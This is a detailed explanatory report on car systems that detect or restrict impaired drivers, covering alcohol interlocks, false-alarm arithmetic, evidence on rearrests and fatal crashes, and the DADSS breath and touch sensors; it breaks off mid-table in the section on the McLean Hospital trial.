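# Cars that stop or restrict an impaired driver: sensors, false alarms and the ethics of overruling the person at the wheel

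## Impaired drivers and how a car can respond

An impaired-driver system in a car checks whether the driver is fit to drive and responds if the driver seems impaired. Many US states make people convicted of drunk driving install an alcohol interlock, a breath tester wired to the ignition that keeps the engine from starting if it detects alcohol above a set level. Newer cars often have a driver monitoring system, which uses a camera, usually infrared and aimed at the face, and software to work out where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are closing. Some cars can also brake to a standstill when the driver stops responding. Engineers are now trying to develop systems that can check every driver for impairment, including drunkenness, without requiring anyone to blow into a tube. A 2021 US law requires a standard for such technology in new cars.

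All of these systems sometimes act against a sober person or miss a drunk one. The harm depends on the kind of impairment, what the car does about it and whether the car is already moving.

### Five kinds of impairment

Impairment here means a temporary state in which a person cannot drive safely. Its causes differ widely in how quickly they take effect, how long they last and what signs a sensor can detect.

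| Kind | Onset | Duration | What a sensor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Minutes to an hour or more after drinking | Hours | Alcohol itself, in breath and blood; changes in gaze and steering |
| Other drugs | Varies with the drug and the dose | Usually hours | No single substance; changes in eyes and driving |
| Drowsiness | Builds over minutes or hours | Until the driver sleeps | Long blinks, yawning, drifting in the lane |
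| Distraction | Immediate | Often seconds | Eyes off the road, hands on a phone |
| Sudden illness | Seconds to minutes | Until recovery or treatment | Closed eyes, slumped posture, no reaction to warnings |

Alcohol is the easiest of these to measure, because the cause of the impairment is a substance in the body. It passes through the walls of the stomach and small intestine into the blood and builds up until the liver breaks it down. Blood alcohol concentration (BAC) is the weight of alcohol in a given volume of blood, measured in the United States in grams per decilitre (g/dL). The legal limit is 0.08 g/dL, or 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres, in every state except Utah, which sets 0.05. Some alcohol also leaves through the lungs, so a device can measure the alcohol in exhaled air, called breath alcohol concentration (BrAC), and use a fixed ratio to estimate BAC. Because absorption takes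 time, someone who finishes a last drink and walks straight to the car may have a BAC that is still rising when the engine starts.

Alcohol impairs driving well below the limit. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, people at 0.02 already track moving objects less well and struggle to do two things at once. At 0.10 they have trouble braking and keeping their lane. Drivers at 0.08 are about four times as likely to crash as drivers with no alcohol, and drivers at 0.15 are at least twelve times as likely. Of the 13,500 drivers in fatal crashes in 2024 who had any alcohol in their blood, 56 percent were at 0.15 or higher, according to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026). This helps designers somewhat, because a sensor too coarse to separate 0.07 from 0.09 might still detect a driver at 0.15.

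With other drugs, a car has no single substance or effect to detect. The European Commission's *New report from the European Road Safety Observatory* (2023) links the highest crash risk, at least five times the normal level, to amphetamines, to several drugs taken together and to drugs combined with alcohol. A breath tester built for alcohol detects none of the drugs. A camera can look for their effects, but stimulants and sedatives affect a person's eyes and driving differently.

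Drowsiness can impair a driver as much as alcohol. *Wake Up Call 2026 Update* (Macek, 2026), a report for the association of US state highway safety offices, cites an experiment in which 17 to 19 hours without sleep impaired performance at least as much as a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05. Coffee and breaks help for a while. Police often find no evidence of drowsiness after a crash, because it leaves nothing in the blood to test and the crash tends to wake the driver. The best observations come from a study that put cameras in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers between 2010 and 2013. Researchers used footage of the drivers' eyes to estimate that people are drowsy during 1.57 percent of ordinary driving.

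NHTSA defines distraction as the kind of inattention in which a driver turns from driving to some other activity. It can end almost before a system reacts. NHTSA estimates that reading or sending a text takes a driver's eyes off the road for about five seconds, long enough at 55 mph to travel the length of a football field. A camera can detect that glance, but it provides much less evidence of distraction when a driver looks straight ahead while absorbed in a phone call.

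Sudden illness includes heart attacks, strokes, seizures and fainting. A driver who seems healthy can lose consciousness moments later, so a check before the journey may find nothing. US fatal-crash data do not include a separate count of sudden illness. Macek reports that about 1.8 percent of drivers in fatal crashes in 2023 fell into a group that combines those who were ill or blacked out with those who were drowsy, fatigued or asleep.

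### The toll

NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths in 2024 in crashes where at least one driver had a BAC of 0.08 or more, 30 percent of the 39,254 people killed on US roads that year. The agency estimates BAC statistically for drivers with no test result. The label "alcohol-impaired" means only that such a driver was involved, not that alcohol caused the crash. *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), an NHTSA report to Congress, separately estimates that alcohol was a causal factor in 94 percent of these crashes. Most of the dead, 7,247 people, were the impaired drivers themselves. Another 1,483 were their passengers, and 3,174 were people outside the impaired driver's vehicle, including pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.

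The official figures for the other causes are far smaller and far less reliable. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 3,208 deaths in crashes involving a distracted driver and 644 involving a drowsy one. Both numbers are based on police reports by officers who did not see the driver before the crash. For drowsiness, Macek compares the 633 deaths officially reported for 2023 with an estimate of 6,326 from a model based on detailed crash investigations. For distraction, NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) cites an estimate of 10,546 deaths in 2019 that drew on direct observation of drivers, about three times the usual yearly count. The categories also overlap, since a drunk driver may be half asleep or looking at a phone, so adding the figures would count some deaths more than once.

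The European Commission attributes about a quarter of road deaths in the European Union to alcohol. Its *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025* gives a preliminary total of around 19,400 deaths for that year. If that share still holds, alcohol played a part in about 4,850 of them.

### Sense, infer, decide, act

Every system that responds to an impaired driver follows the same sequence. A sensor takes a reading, software infers the driver's state from it, a rule determines whether that state calls for a response, and the car carries out the response. With an interlock, the driver blows into a device that converts breath alcohol to an estimated BAC and compares it with a preset limit, usually 0.02, to determine whether the engine will start. A drowsiness system requires more processing. A camera films the eyes, software extracts an indicator such as blink rate, a model converts the indicator into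 a level of drowsiness, and a chime sounds if the level passes a threshold.

In *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021) make their main distinction between characterising the driver's state and deciding how to respond to it. They found that research dealt almost exclusively with the first. This gap matters because a car can assess the driver's state correctly and still respond badly.

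Engineers can detect drunkenness by measuring the alcohol in breath or tissue, or by inferring it from gaze, facial features and the way the car moves. Measurement detects the cause directly, but only for the substance the sensor was built for. Inference could in principle catch any kind of impairment, but its signs are ambiguous, since long blinks and a wandering lane position can have more than one cause. Driver assistance also removes some of the signs. As Halin and colleagues point out, speed is no evidence of the driver's condition while adaptive cruise control is setting it. The same must be true of lane position while the car steers itself.

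Detection is passive if it requires no deliberate action from the driver, as with a camera. An interlock is not passive, because the driver has to blow into a tube before each journey. People convicted of drunk driving can be made to do this, but a system meant for every motorist has to be passive.

### What the car can do, and when

The mildest response is a warning, such as a dashboard light, a sound, or a vibration in the seat or steering wheel, which often intensifies if the driver does not react. Anything beyond a warning is an intervention. The car can limit its speed, which leaves the driver in control but gives everyone more time to react and makes a collision less violent. It can also prevent the driver from starting it. The strongest intervention is a controlled stop, in which a moving car brakes to a standstill and, in some models, also steers.

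Warnings suit distraction best, because a distracted driver can correct the problem at once by looking up. A drowsy driver may become alert for a few minutes and then grow drowsy again. Warnings are less suited to alcohol because they rely on the driver's judgement, which alcohol impairs. NHTSA notes that failing to recognise one's own impairment is often a symptom of being impaired. An unconscious driver will not respond at all, and emergency stop systems use that lack of response as a signal to intervene.

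Refusing to start is a strong measure with a fairly safe result, because the car stays parked. It stops a drunk driver from setting off, but a false alarm strands a sober person, which may be anything from a nuisance to a serious matter depending on where they are and why they need to leave. Refusal works only if the condition exists and a sensor can detect it before the car moves, so it can't help when a driver reads a text message ten minutes later or has a seizure on the way home. A system that infers impairment from behaviour also needs time to observe the driver. In one US study of drowsiness, researchers watched one to three minutes of video of each driver's eyes before a crash. A system that needs about that long will often reach its result when the car is already in traffic.

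Intervening safely is harder once the car is moving. NHTSA regards preventing or limiting movement as probably effective when a system detects alcohol before the car sets off, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane "may lead to significant unintended consequences." On a motorway, traffic behind at 110 km/h covers about 30 metres every second, and few drivers expect a stationary car. Sharply limiting the car's speed creates a milder version of the same problem. Whether a stop is worth the risk depends on what would happen otherwise. If the driver is unconscious, nobody is controlling the car, so stopping may well be better, even in a live lane. The choice is harder when the driver has had too much to drink but is still steering. If the system has misjudged a sober driver, stopping puts them in danger for no benefit.

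### Counting the errors

A false positive occurs when a system judges a fit driver to be impaired, and a false negative when it misses an impaired one. Sensitivity is the share of impaired drivers the system detects, and specificity is the share of fit drivers it correctly judges to be fit. The probability that an alarm is correct depends on both figures and on the base rate, which is the share of all trips on which the driver is impaired.

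In a hypothetical group of 1,000 drivers, 20 are drunk. This base rate of 2 percent is plausible, since the European Commission cites an estimate that drivers over the legal limit cover 1.5 to 2 percent of the kilometres driven in the EU. The hypothetical system that checks these drivers has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
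| Drunk | 18 | 2 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Sober | 49 (false positives) | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 949 of the 1,000 drivers, yet 49 of its 67 alarms, nearly three in four, are for sober drivers. Sober drivers so outnumber drunk ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a device that never raised an alarm would be right about 980 of these drivers but miss every drunk one.

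With *b* for the base rate, the general formula is:

Share of alarms that are correct = (*b* × sensitivity) ÷ [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity)]

If the same system monitored 1,000 drivers leaving a town centre late at night, and 200 of them were drunk, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so about 82 percent of its alarms would be correct. With the same sensor, the share of correct alarms rises when more of the drivers are drunk. This is one reason a device that works tolerably for a high-risk group can be a poor choice for every car. Over all the trips in a country, even a tiny error rate would mean stopping a great many sober drivers.

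If designers lower the threshold at which the system reacts, it catches more impaired drivers but also raises more false alarms for fit ones. The right threshold depends on how the car responds. Forty-nine false alarms in 1,000 trips might be merely irritating if the car only chimes, but they would be intolerable if each one stopped the car on a motorway.

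## Alcohol interlocks for convicted drivers

US courts and licensing agencies have used interlocks widely since the 1990s, mostly for people convicted of drunk driving. No other impaired-driver system has kept so many cars from starting for so long. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a US campaign group, has lobbied since 2006 for laws requiring interlocks for everyone convicted, including first offenders. MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) lists 34 states and Washington, D.C., with such laws. An interlock order typically lasts at least six months.

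The first designs tested the driver's performance rather than measuring alcohol. *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) describes a prototype called the Quick Key, which tested reaction time. People's performance varies so much that such devices produced many false positives, so developers turned to measuring alcohol in the breath. The first breath-alcohol interlock appeared in 1970 but was unreliable in some conditions and too easy to cheat. Better devices arrived in the 1990s, and NHTSA issued a model standard for them in 1992.

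### How an interlock works

To start the car, the driver blows into a handset long enough for air from deep in the lungs to reach the sensor. The sensor is a fuel cell with two platinum electrodes. Alcohol reacts at one of them and releases electrons, producing a small electric current that rises with the amount of alcohol. The device converts this current into an estimated BAC. If the result is above the preset limit, known as the set point, the ignition stays locked and the driver has to try again later.

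The usual set point of 0.02 is a quarter of the legal limit in most states. Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, treats anything below 0.02 as zero for practical purposes. The low set point is meant to stop convicted drivers from driving after any drinking, so an interlock will often block a driver who is under the standard legal limit.

After the first test, drivers must pass further tests every 20 to 30 minutes while the car is in use, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes. These retests can catch a driver who drinks after setting off, who had a sober friend start the engine, or whose BAC was still rising at the first test.

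If the driver fails a retest, the horn sounds and the lights flash until the driver turns the car off. The interlock does not cut the engine, because doing so in traffic could leave the car without power in a live lane, with heavier steering and weaker brakes. The alarm pressures the driver to pull over, but until they do, a person who has been drinking is still driving the car.

The device logs every breath result and every engine start. Drivers must bring the car to a service centre, typically every 30 to 60 days, where technicians look for signs of tampering, download the log and calibrate the sensor. Newer models can send results to the authorities daily or in real time, and some photograph the person blowing. Some users try to cheat or bypass the device, but Voas reports that its safeguards defeat or detect most attempts.

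### Sober drivers who cannot start the car

An interlock estimates BAC on the assumption that the alcohol in a breath sample came from the blood through the lungs. Alcohol left in the mouth can therefore produce a high reading in a sober person. Common sources are mouthwash, breath spray, some liquid medicines and foods made with alcohol, such as rum desserts. Yeast can also leave traces of alcohol in fresh bread and pastries. With a set point as low as 0.02, a small residue may be enough to lock the ignition.

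A driver whose reading may come from alcohol in the mouth can rinse with water, wait and blow again. Mouth alcohol usually disappears within about 15 minutes, while alcohol in the blood takes hours to clear. If a first reading of 0.06 drops to zero after 15 minutes, the alcohol was almost certainly in the mouth. Two similar readings suggest that the driver has been drinking. The interlock logs both readings, so a court or licensing agency can distinguish the two cases later. The delay is a small inconvenience for someone who might otherwise have no licence, but it would be harder to justify for every motorist.

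A sober driver can also be stranded when the sensor is working properly. On 14 March 2026 a cyberattack struck Intoxalock, an Iowa company that supplies interlocks, and the company paused some of its systems. Intoxalock (2026) told customers that their devices were still operating, but service centres could not calibrate them. Some Connecticut drivers need a calibration every 25 to 30 days to keep using their cars (CT Mirror, 2026). Some drivers whose deadline fell during the outage could not start the engine.

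The company estimated that 7 to 10 percent of its roughly 6,000 Connecticut customers, or about 420 to 600 people, were due for calibration in that period. Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) puts the number affected nationwide in the thousands. One repair shop in Maine had a car park full of vehicles that would not start for at least a week. Intoxalock began offering 10-day extensions on 18 March, though not in every state, and restored its systems on 22 March. It also promised to cover towing costs.

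Locking the car after a missed calibration stops offenders from neglecting the device, but in this case it also stranded drivers who were not at fault for missing it. Designers could add an automatic grace period when the service network is down, though the authorities would then have to rely a little longer on sensors overdue for calibration.

### Rearrests before and after removal

Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of interlocks for people arrested or convicted for drunk driving. Eleven came from *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, an earlier review for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses medical evidence. Most of the studies compared offenders with an interlock to offenders with a suspended licence, and counted how many in each group were arrested again for drunk driving.

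The table gives the risk of rearrest relative to the comparison group. A value of 1 means no difference, and 0.25 means a quarter of the risk.

| Evidence | Interlock on the car | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Median of nine non-randomised studies | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Randomised trial in Maryland | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| New Mexico, repeat offenders | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| New Mexico, first offenders | 0.39 | 0.82 |

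The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, a public summary of the review, gives a median reduction of 67 percent while the interlock is on the car. Campaigners often quote this figure without adding that the benefit largely disappears once the interlock is removed. The differences that remained after that in Maryland and New Mexico could be due to chance.

Most of these studies are open to selection effects, because offenders who get an interlock differ from those who do not. In the studies that Elder and colleagues reviewed, people with interlocks tended to be older, earn more and drive more. Someone with a steady job and their own car may be less likely to reoffend with or without a device. But some of the interlock groups had more offences or more serious ones, which would make the device look less effective than it is. The programmes enrolled a median of only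 13 percent of offenders, so a small and unusual group could easily have shaped the results.

The Maryland trial largely avoids this problem because it randomly assigned offenders who had successfully applied to get their licences back to either an interlock programme or a control group. *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks*, from the New Zealand Ministry of Justice, reports that 17 of the 698 people in the interlock group reoffended (2.4 percent), against 46 of the 689 in the control group (6.7 percent). Only 64 percent of the interlock group had a device installed, so the effect on those who did may have been larger. Few people in either group reoffended, however, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 37 percent to a 79 percent reduction in risk.

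Elder and colleagues also point out that rearrests rose after the devices were removed, which would not be expected if interlock users were simply more careful people. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, an assessment of reviews in this field, rates their review at high risk of bias, partly because its conclusions did not take enough account of the weaknesses of the observational studies, and calls interlocks only "possibly beneficial". "Possibly beneficial" seems too cautious for the period when the device is on the car, since the randomised trial and the observational studies agree closely.

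The effect fades because an interlock stops people from driving after drinking but doesn't treat their drinking problem. Many repeat offenders are dependent on alcohol, and once the device is gone they can drink and drive again. Voas reports that drivers with more blocked starts in their interlock's log are more likely to reoffend after it is removed. Some states therefore extend the order for anyone who keeps failing the breath test, or require several months without a failure before removal. In 2014 Voas noted that nobody had yet shown that these extensions work.

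A Swedish programme combined interlocks with intensive alcohol treatment. None of its 171 participants was rearrested during the follow-up period, compared with 4.4 percent a year among offenders outside the programme. The result is weaker than it looks because researchers left out anyone expelled for failing to follow the treatment plan, and those people were probably among the most likely to reoffend.

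An offender with an interlock can still drive a different car. Voas cites a New Mexico sample in which 76 percent of the interlock users rearrested for drunk driving were in a vehicle without a device. These drivers were only 1.9 percent of all interlock users in the sample.

Interlocks can reduce arrests without reducing every kind of crash. In Quebec, first offenders with interlocks had 3.6 times as many crashes as those with suspended licences, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times as many, probably because people who may drive legally drive more, while those who obey a suspension don't drive at all. Single-vehicle crashes at night, which researchers use as a rough indicator of drunk driving, showed no such increase. In California, interlock users also crashed more than suspended drivers, but at about the same rate as the state's drivers in general.

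### What happened to fatal crashes

Studies of individual offenders cannot show whether interlock laws make the roads safer overall. *Impact of state ignition interlock laws on alcohol-involved crash deaths* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that had made interlocks mandatory for all drunk-driving convictions with 32 that had not, using data from 1999 to 2013. It measured how the rate of alcohol-involved crash deaths changed in each state after its law took effect, relative to changes in the other states over the same years. The adjusted rate was 4.7 deaths per 100,000 people a year in states with the laws, 15 percent lower than the 5.5 in the other states. The effect became apparent three years after a law took effect.

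The confidence interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 1.5 deaths per 100,000, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Kaufman and Wiebe also checked ten states with more complete alcohol tests. According to CrimeSolutions, they found no statistically significant difference there between crashes that involved alcohol and those that did not. Interlocks should mainly affect crashes that involve alcohol, but ten states may be too few to detect this.

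*State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes* (Teoh, Fell and colleagues, 2021) covered a longer period, 2001 to 2019, and used a different comparison. For each state and quarter, it compared the number of alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes with the number of drivers in fatal crashes that involved no impaired driver. Safer cars, new speed limits and changes in traffic should affect both groups, so a fall among impaired drivers alone is more likely to come from measures against drunk driving. The study excluded California because the rules there varied by county.

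Laws requiring interlocks for all offenders were associated with 26 percent fewer drivers with a BAC of 0.08 or above in fatal crashes, compared with having no interlock law. The associated reduction was 20 percent for laws that covered only repeat offenders and those arrested with a high BAC, and 9 percent for laws that covered only repeat offenders. The benefit grows with the number of people covered, which is encouraging. But Teoh and colleagues could not measure how strictly each state enforced its drunk-driving laws, and a state that tightens its interlock law may well be increasing police checks too.

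The 26 percent is surprisingly large. Elder and colleagues cite estimates that 35 to 40 percent of drinking drivers killed in crashes had an earlier drunk-driving offence. Voas puts the share of offenders who installed an interlock at about 20 percent in 2013. If the device prevents two-thirds of their drunk driving, the direct effect on such deaths would be at most:

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

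Even if 64 percent of offenders installed an interlock, as in the Maryland trial, the figure would be only 17 percent. Both calculations assume that the interlock stays on the car permanently, but most come off after months or a few years.

Something besides blocked ignitions must account for the rest. Teoh and colleagues suggest that the laws deter people, who may drink less before driving if they know that a first conviction brings an expensive and embarrassing device. Differences in enforcement could also contribute. Teoh and colleagues cite other researchers who found smaller effects, including a 7 percent fall in fatal crashes involving a driver at 0.08 or above. The laws probably save lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and much of it may come from drivers who never have an interlock.

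Installing interlocks in more offenders' cars is therefore an obvious way to improve the results. In 37 states, at least some offenders can avoid the device by waiting until the order or suspension ends, according to MADD. Many keep driving without a licence in the meantime. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied Washington State as it strengthened its interlock rules. Its *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* reports more installations and less reoffending, but also more charges reduced to offences that did not require an interlock. Making the alternative less attractive also increases installations. When one programme's alternative was electronically monitored home arrest, about two-thirds of offenders chose the interlock.

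### Counting blocked starts

According to figures MADD collects from the major interlock suppliers, the devices blocked 2,656,155 attempts to start a car in 2025 at readings of 0.02 or higher. Of these, 336,883 were at 0.08 or higher, so about 87 percent were below the limit that applies to most drivers. Since December 2006, the devices have blocked 5,695,274 attempts at 0.08 or higher.

Each blocked start shows that somebody blew into the device, it registered alcohol above the set point and the car did not start. This is good evidence that interlocks work as intended and that many convicted drivers still try to drive after drinking. It does not show that a drunk person would otherwise have driven away. Some users may blow just to check whether they are fit to drive, knowing the car will not start if they fail. Others may have triggered the device with alcohol left in their mouth. One person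 can also account for several blocked starts by trying repeatedly on the same evening, so the total is not a count of drivers. It is not a count of crashes prevented either, because most drunk drivers reach their destination without crashing.

The count also leaves out much of what interlocks may achieve, because the log doesn't record a driver who takes a taxi knowing that the car wouldn't start. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in the United States in 2020, or about 380 for every start blocked at 0.08 or above in 2025. Blocked starts at that level fell from 404,930 in 2023 to 336,883 in 2025, but the totals alone don't show whether users were drinking less before driving or fewer people had the device.

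### Interlocks beyond convicted drivers

In Sweden, interlocks are also common in vehicles whose drivers have no conviction. Bus, taxi and haulage companies have installed them voluntarily, and some local authorities ask for them when buying transport services. An employer can make the test part of the job, like a vehicle safety check. Far fewer professional drivers than convicted drivers will have been drinking, so a larger share of the alarms will be false. A company needs a quick way to repeat the test, and a replacement driver when the reading is right.

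The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to have a standard interface for connecting an alcohol interlock. The rule took effect for new models in July 2022 and for all new cars in July 2024. Cars still leave the factory without a breath tester, and the EU does not require anyone to use an interlock. The interface should make installation simpler for courts, employers and private owners, because wiring a device into a modern car's electronics can otherwise be difficult.

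In its Road Safety Strategy, published in early 2026, the British government promised to consult on whether to use interlocks. By November, road safety experts were urging it to require them, as AutoSpies' *UK Ponders Breathalyzers In Cars To Curb Drunk Driving Epidemic* (2026) reported. They cited a reduction in reoffending of up to 67 percent, a result that applies to offenders while the device is on the car. Extending interlocks to all drivers would draw objections that it is paternalistic, and would be hard to impose without accurate contactless breath sensors.

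## The DADSS breath and touch sensors

The Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS) is a joint programme of NHTSA and the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety (ACTS), a nonprofit that carmakers fund. Since February 2008 they have been working on a sensor meant to measure every driver's alcohol level without a mouthpiece, and so quickly that a sober person hardly notices. By 2025 the programme had cost about $167 million, three-quarters of it federal money, according to Government Technology's *Decade After Prototype, Anti-Drunken Driving Tech Ready to Deploy*.

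After testing early prototypes, DADSS engineers continued with two approaches. A breath sensor uses infrared light to analyse the air around the driver, and a touch sensor shines near-infrared light into the skin. Both only measure alcohol. Carmakers and NHTSA would decide what alcohol level triggers a response, and whether the car warns the driver, limits its speed or refuses to move.

### Correcting for diluted breath

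An interlock's mouthpiece delivers undiluted air from deep in the lungs. Without one, breath mixes with cabin air before it reaches the sensor, and the amount of mixing varies from breath to breath. The same low alcohol reading could therefore come from a slightly drunk driver leaning forward or a very drunk one leaning back.

The DADSS breath sensor, developed by the Swedish company Senseair, measures carbon dioxide (CO2) as well as alcohol to correct for the dilution of breath in cabin air. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles* (Pirooz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle. Exhaled air is about 5 percent CO2, or 50,000 parts per million (ppm), while ordinary air contains about 350 to 450 ppm. As breath spreads through the cabin, its alcohol and CO2 thin out together, so software can use the CO2 reading to calculate the original alcohol concentration.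 Work on less obtrusive breath screening began in 2005, before DADSS existed, according to *Development and Evaluation of Algorithms for Breath Alcohol Screening*.

A small fan draws air into a chamber where an infrared beam bounces between mirrors. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, absorbs light at one wavelength and CO2 at another, so the light lost at each wavelength shows the concentration of that gas. Because breath is humid, the designers chose an ethanol wavelength that water vapour does not absorb. The sensor takes five readings a second, so the software can separate the quick rise and fall of a single breath from the steadier background in the cabin.

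Suppose the sensor finds 0.019 milligrams of ethanol per litre of air, and 2,500 ppm more CO2 than in the background air:

Dilution = 50,000 ÷ 2,500 = 20-fold

Ethanol in the undiluted breath = 0.019 × 20 = 0.38 mg/L

Ethanol in the blood = 0.38 × 2,100 = 798 mg/L, or about 0.08 g/dL

The last step relies on a convention: US breath testers assume that a litre of blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as a litre of air from deep in the lungs. The true ratio varies between people and with conditions, and Pirooz and colleagues cite a reported range of 1,128 to 2,989. Across that range, a breath concentration of 0.38 mg/L could mean a BAC anywhere from 0.043 to 0.114. These are extremes, and interlocks and police breath testers have the same problem. A better infrared sensor cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the body.

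### A specification stricter than police equipment

Biondo, Zaouk and Sundararajan, in *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, describe how the programme set error limits for a sensor that would go into every car. They define accuracy as how far the average reading lies from the true value, and precision as the standard deviation of repeated readings. The programme started with the requirements for the evidential breath testers that US police use on arrested drivers.

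They then applied "six sigma", a manufacturing standard that allows for errors of up to six standard deviations and corresponds to about 3.4 failures per million. The table shows what this means for a driver at exactly 0.08 (all values in g/dL).

| | Police evidential tester | DADSS specification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (average error) | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| Precision (standard deviation) | 0.0042 | 0.0003 |
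| Possible readings at a true BAC of 0.08 | 0.0498 to 0.1102 | 0.0779 to 0.0821 |

A car with a police-grade device would have to refuse to start at any reading above about 0.05 to be sure of stopping everyone at 0.08. It could then block someone whose true BAC was 0.02. A sensor that met the DADSS specification would allow a threshold of 0.0779, and only drivers above roughly 0.075 would risk a wrongful refusal.

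The specification is looser away from the legal limit, allowing an error of 0.001 at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12. It is difficult to verify because, according to NHTSA, researchers needed test gases four times as precise as the sensor to check it at 0.08.

The sensor must also produce a result within 325 milliseconds, about as long as an electronic immobiliser takes to let a car start. Biondo and colleagues note that existing breath testers can take 30 seconds or more. The hardware must last 15 years or 187,500 miles without maintenance. Perfume, aftershave, tobacco smoke and mouthwash must not distort the reading.

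Dilution makes the accuracy target especially hard to reach, because correcting for 20-fold dilution also multiplies any error in the ethanol reading by 20. Pirooz and colleagues report a resolution of 0.3 micrograms of ethanol per litre of air for the newest design, Generation 4. At 20-fold dilution, that corresponds to a BAC of about 0.0013, roughly four times the permitted error at the legal limit. Averaging several breaths reduces random errors, but it takes longer than a third of a second. Government Technology reports that the passive version now takes about as long as getting in and fastening the seat belt. That is much slower than the original target, but few drivers would mind.

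### Telling the driver's breath from a passenger's

Measuring CO2 corrects for dilution but does not identify who exhaled. Everyone's breath contains roughly the same share of CO2, so when two people's breath mixes, the calculated BAC is an average weighted by how much each contributes. If a sober driver supplies three-quarters of the exhaled air in a sample and a passenger at 0.16 supplies the rest, the result is 0.04. If they contribute equally, it is 0.08, and the sober driver could be unable to start the car. Conversely, a driver at 0.10 whose sober passengers supply a quarter of the sample would get a reading of 0.075 and be able to start the car.

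Designated drivers would suffer most if the sensor mistook passengers' alcohol for the driver's, since they regularly drive several drunk people while sober. Opening the windows or turning on the fan also changes the mixture of breath and air that reaches the sensor.

The engineers distinguish the driver's breath from a passenger's mainly by putting the sensor where the driver's breath dominates. NHTSA's *In-Vehicle Alcohol Detection Research*, a progress report for the 2022 fiscal year, describes studies of how breath moves through a cabin with passengers and with the heating or air conditioning on. The team chose two positions, one on top of the steering column and one in the driver's door. They found that a wider air inlet helped most, and that drawing in nearby air worked better than channeling the driver's breath into the sensor. Rapid readings also help, because a breath from close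 by produces a sharp peak, while a passenger's breath should arrive more gradually.

In the same year, the team recorded sensor signals while drunk and sober people got into a car in the normal way. They used the recordings to develop software that classifies the driver as drunk or sober from several breaths. If the sample is poor, for example because the driver is wearing a mask, the system may prompt the driver to blow towards the sensor, in which case the test is no longer passive.

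### Reading alcohol through the skin

A touch sensor largely avoids the passenger problem because it measures only the person touching it. The engineers planned to build the sensor into the start button, and NHTSA describes a concept they tested for ensuring that only the driver could press the button.

The sensor shines near-infrared light into the skin, and a detector measures the light that scatters back. Alcohol, water and other substances in tissue each absorb some wavelengths more than others. The software compares the returning light with a reference beam and estimates how much of the absorption comes from alcohol. Zaouk, Willis and colleagues explain in a status report, also titled *Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS)*, that the best wavelengths lie between 1.25 and 2.5 micrometres. The alcohol signal there is hundreds of times stronger than at shorter near-infrared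 wavelengths, but the sensor still has to distinguish it from the signals of other substances in the skin.

The first prototype relied on an optical instrument with moving parts, which suited a laboratory better than a car. The engineers replaced it with small lasers that together produced 40 wavelengths, and later replaced those with tunable lasers that can each produce many. The equipment has shrunk from almost the size of a full dashboard to about the size of a small jewellery box.

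The touch sensor was originally meant to read the fingertip. By 2022 the researchers were using the mound at the base of the thumb, because the skin there has a more consistent thickness and scatters the sensor's light less. In the first test with alcohol, one volunteer drank enough to reach a BAC of about 0.12, then kept his hand on the sensor for around five hours, apart from one break. The sensor detected the alcohol, but a driver starting a car would touch it for far less time.

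Readings became less consistent when volunteers in later tests lifted their hands and put them back. NHTSA reports that variation in hand placement was potentially the largest source of error. The researchers made guides for different hand sizes to hold the palm in position. A driver reaching for a start button in the dark, perhaps with cold or dirty hands, would place their hand much less carefully.

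### The trial at McLean Hospital

The best published evidence on the breath sensor comes from McLean Hospital in Massachusetts, where Pirooz and colleagues compared its readings with blood samples. Between November 2015 and August 2023, 70 volunteers took part on a total of 187 study days. They drank measured amounts of alcohol, usually vodka. Every two or five minutes, they exhaled towards sensors on microphone stands while researchers drew blood through a catheter in one arm.

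The 9,163 pairs of breath and blood readings, across BACs from zero to 0.22, had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The sensor readings therefore accounted for 79 percent of the variation in blood alcohol (an r-squared of 0.79). This is a strong result for a device without a mouthpiece, and it shows that the CO2 method works on real people.

Measuring a driver's alcohol level might be useful because nearly 30 percent of the trial's participants reported feeling safe to drive when they were at the legal limit of 0.08.

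However, the conditions were very different from those in a car. The volunteers sat in a reclining chair with no passengers beside them. Pirooz and colleagues call the samples passive because nobody had to blow into a tube, but the researchers told the volunteers when to exhale and where to aim. Most of the readings came from early sensors that work only at close range.

| Sensor generation | Share of paired readings | Maximum distance from the mouth |
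|---|---|---|
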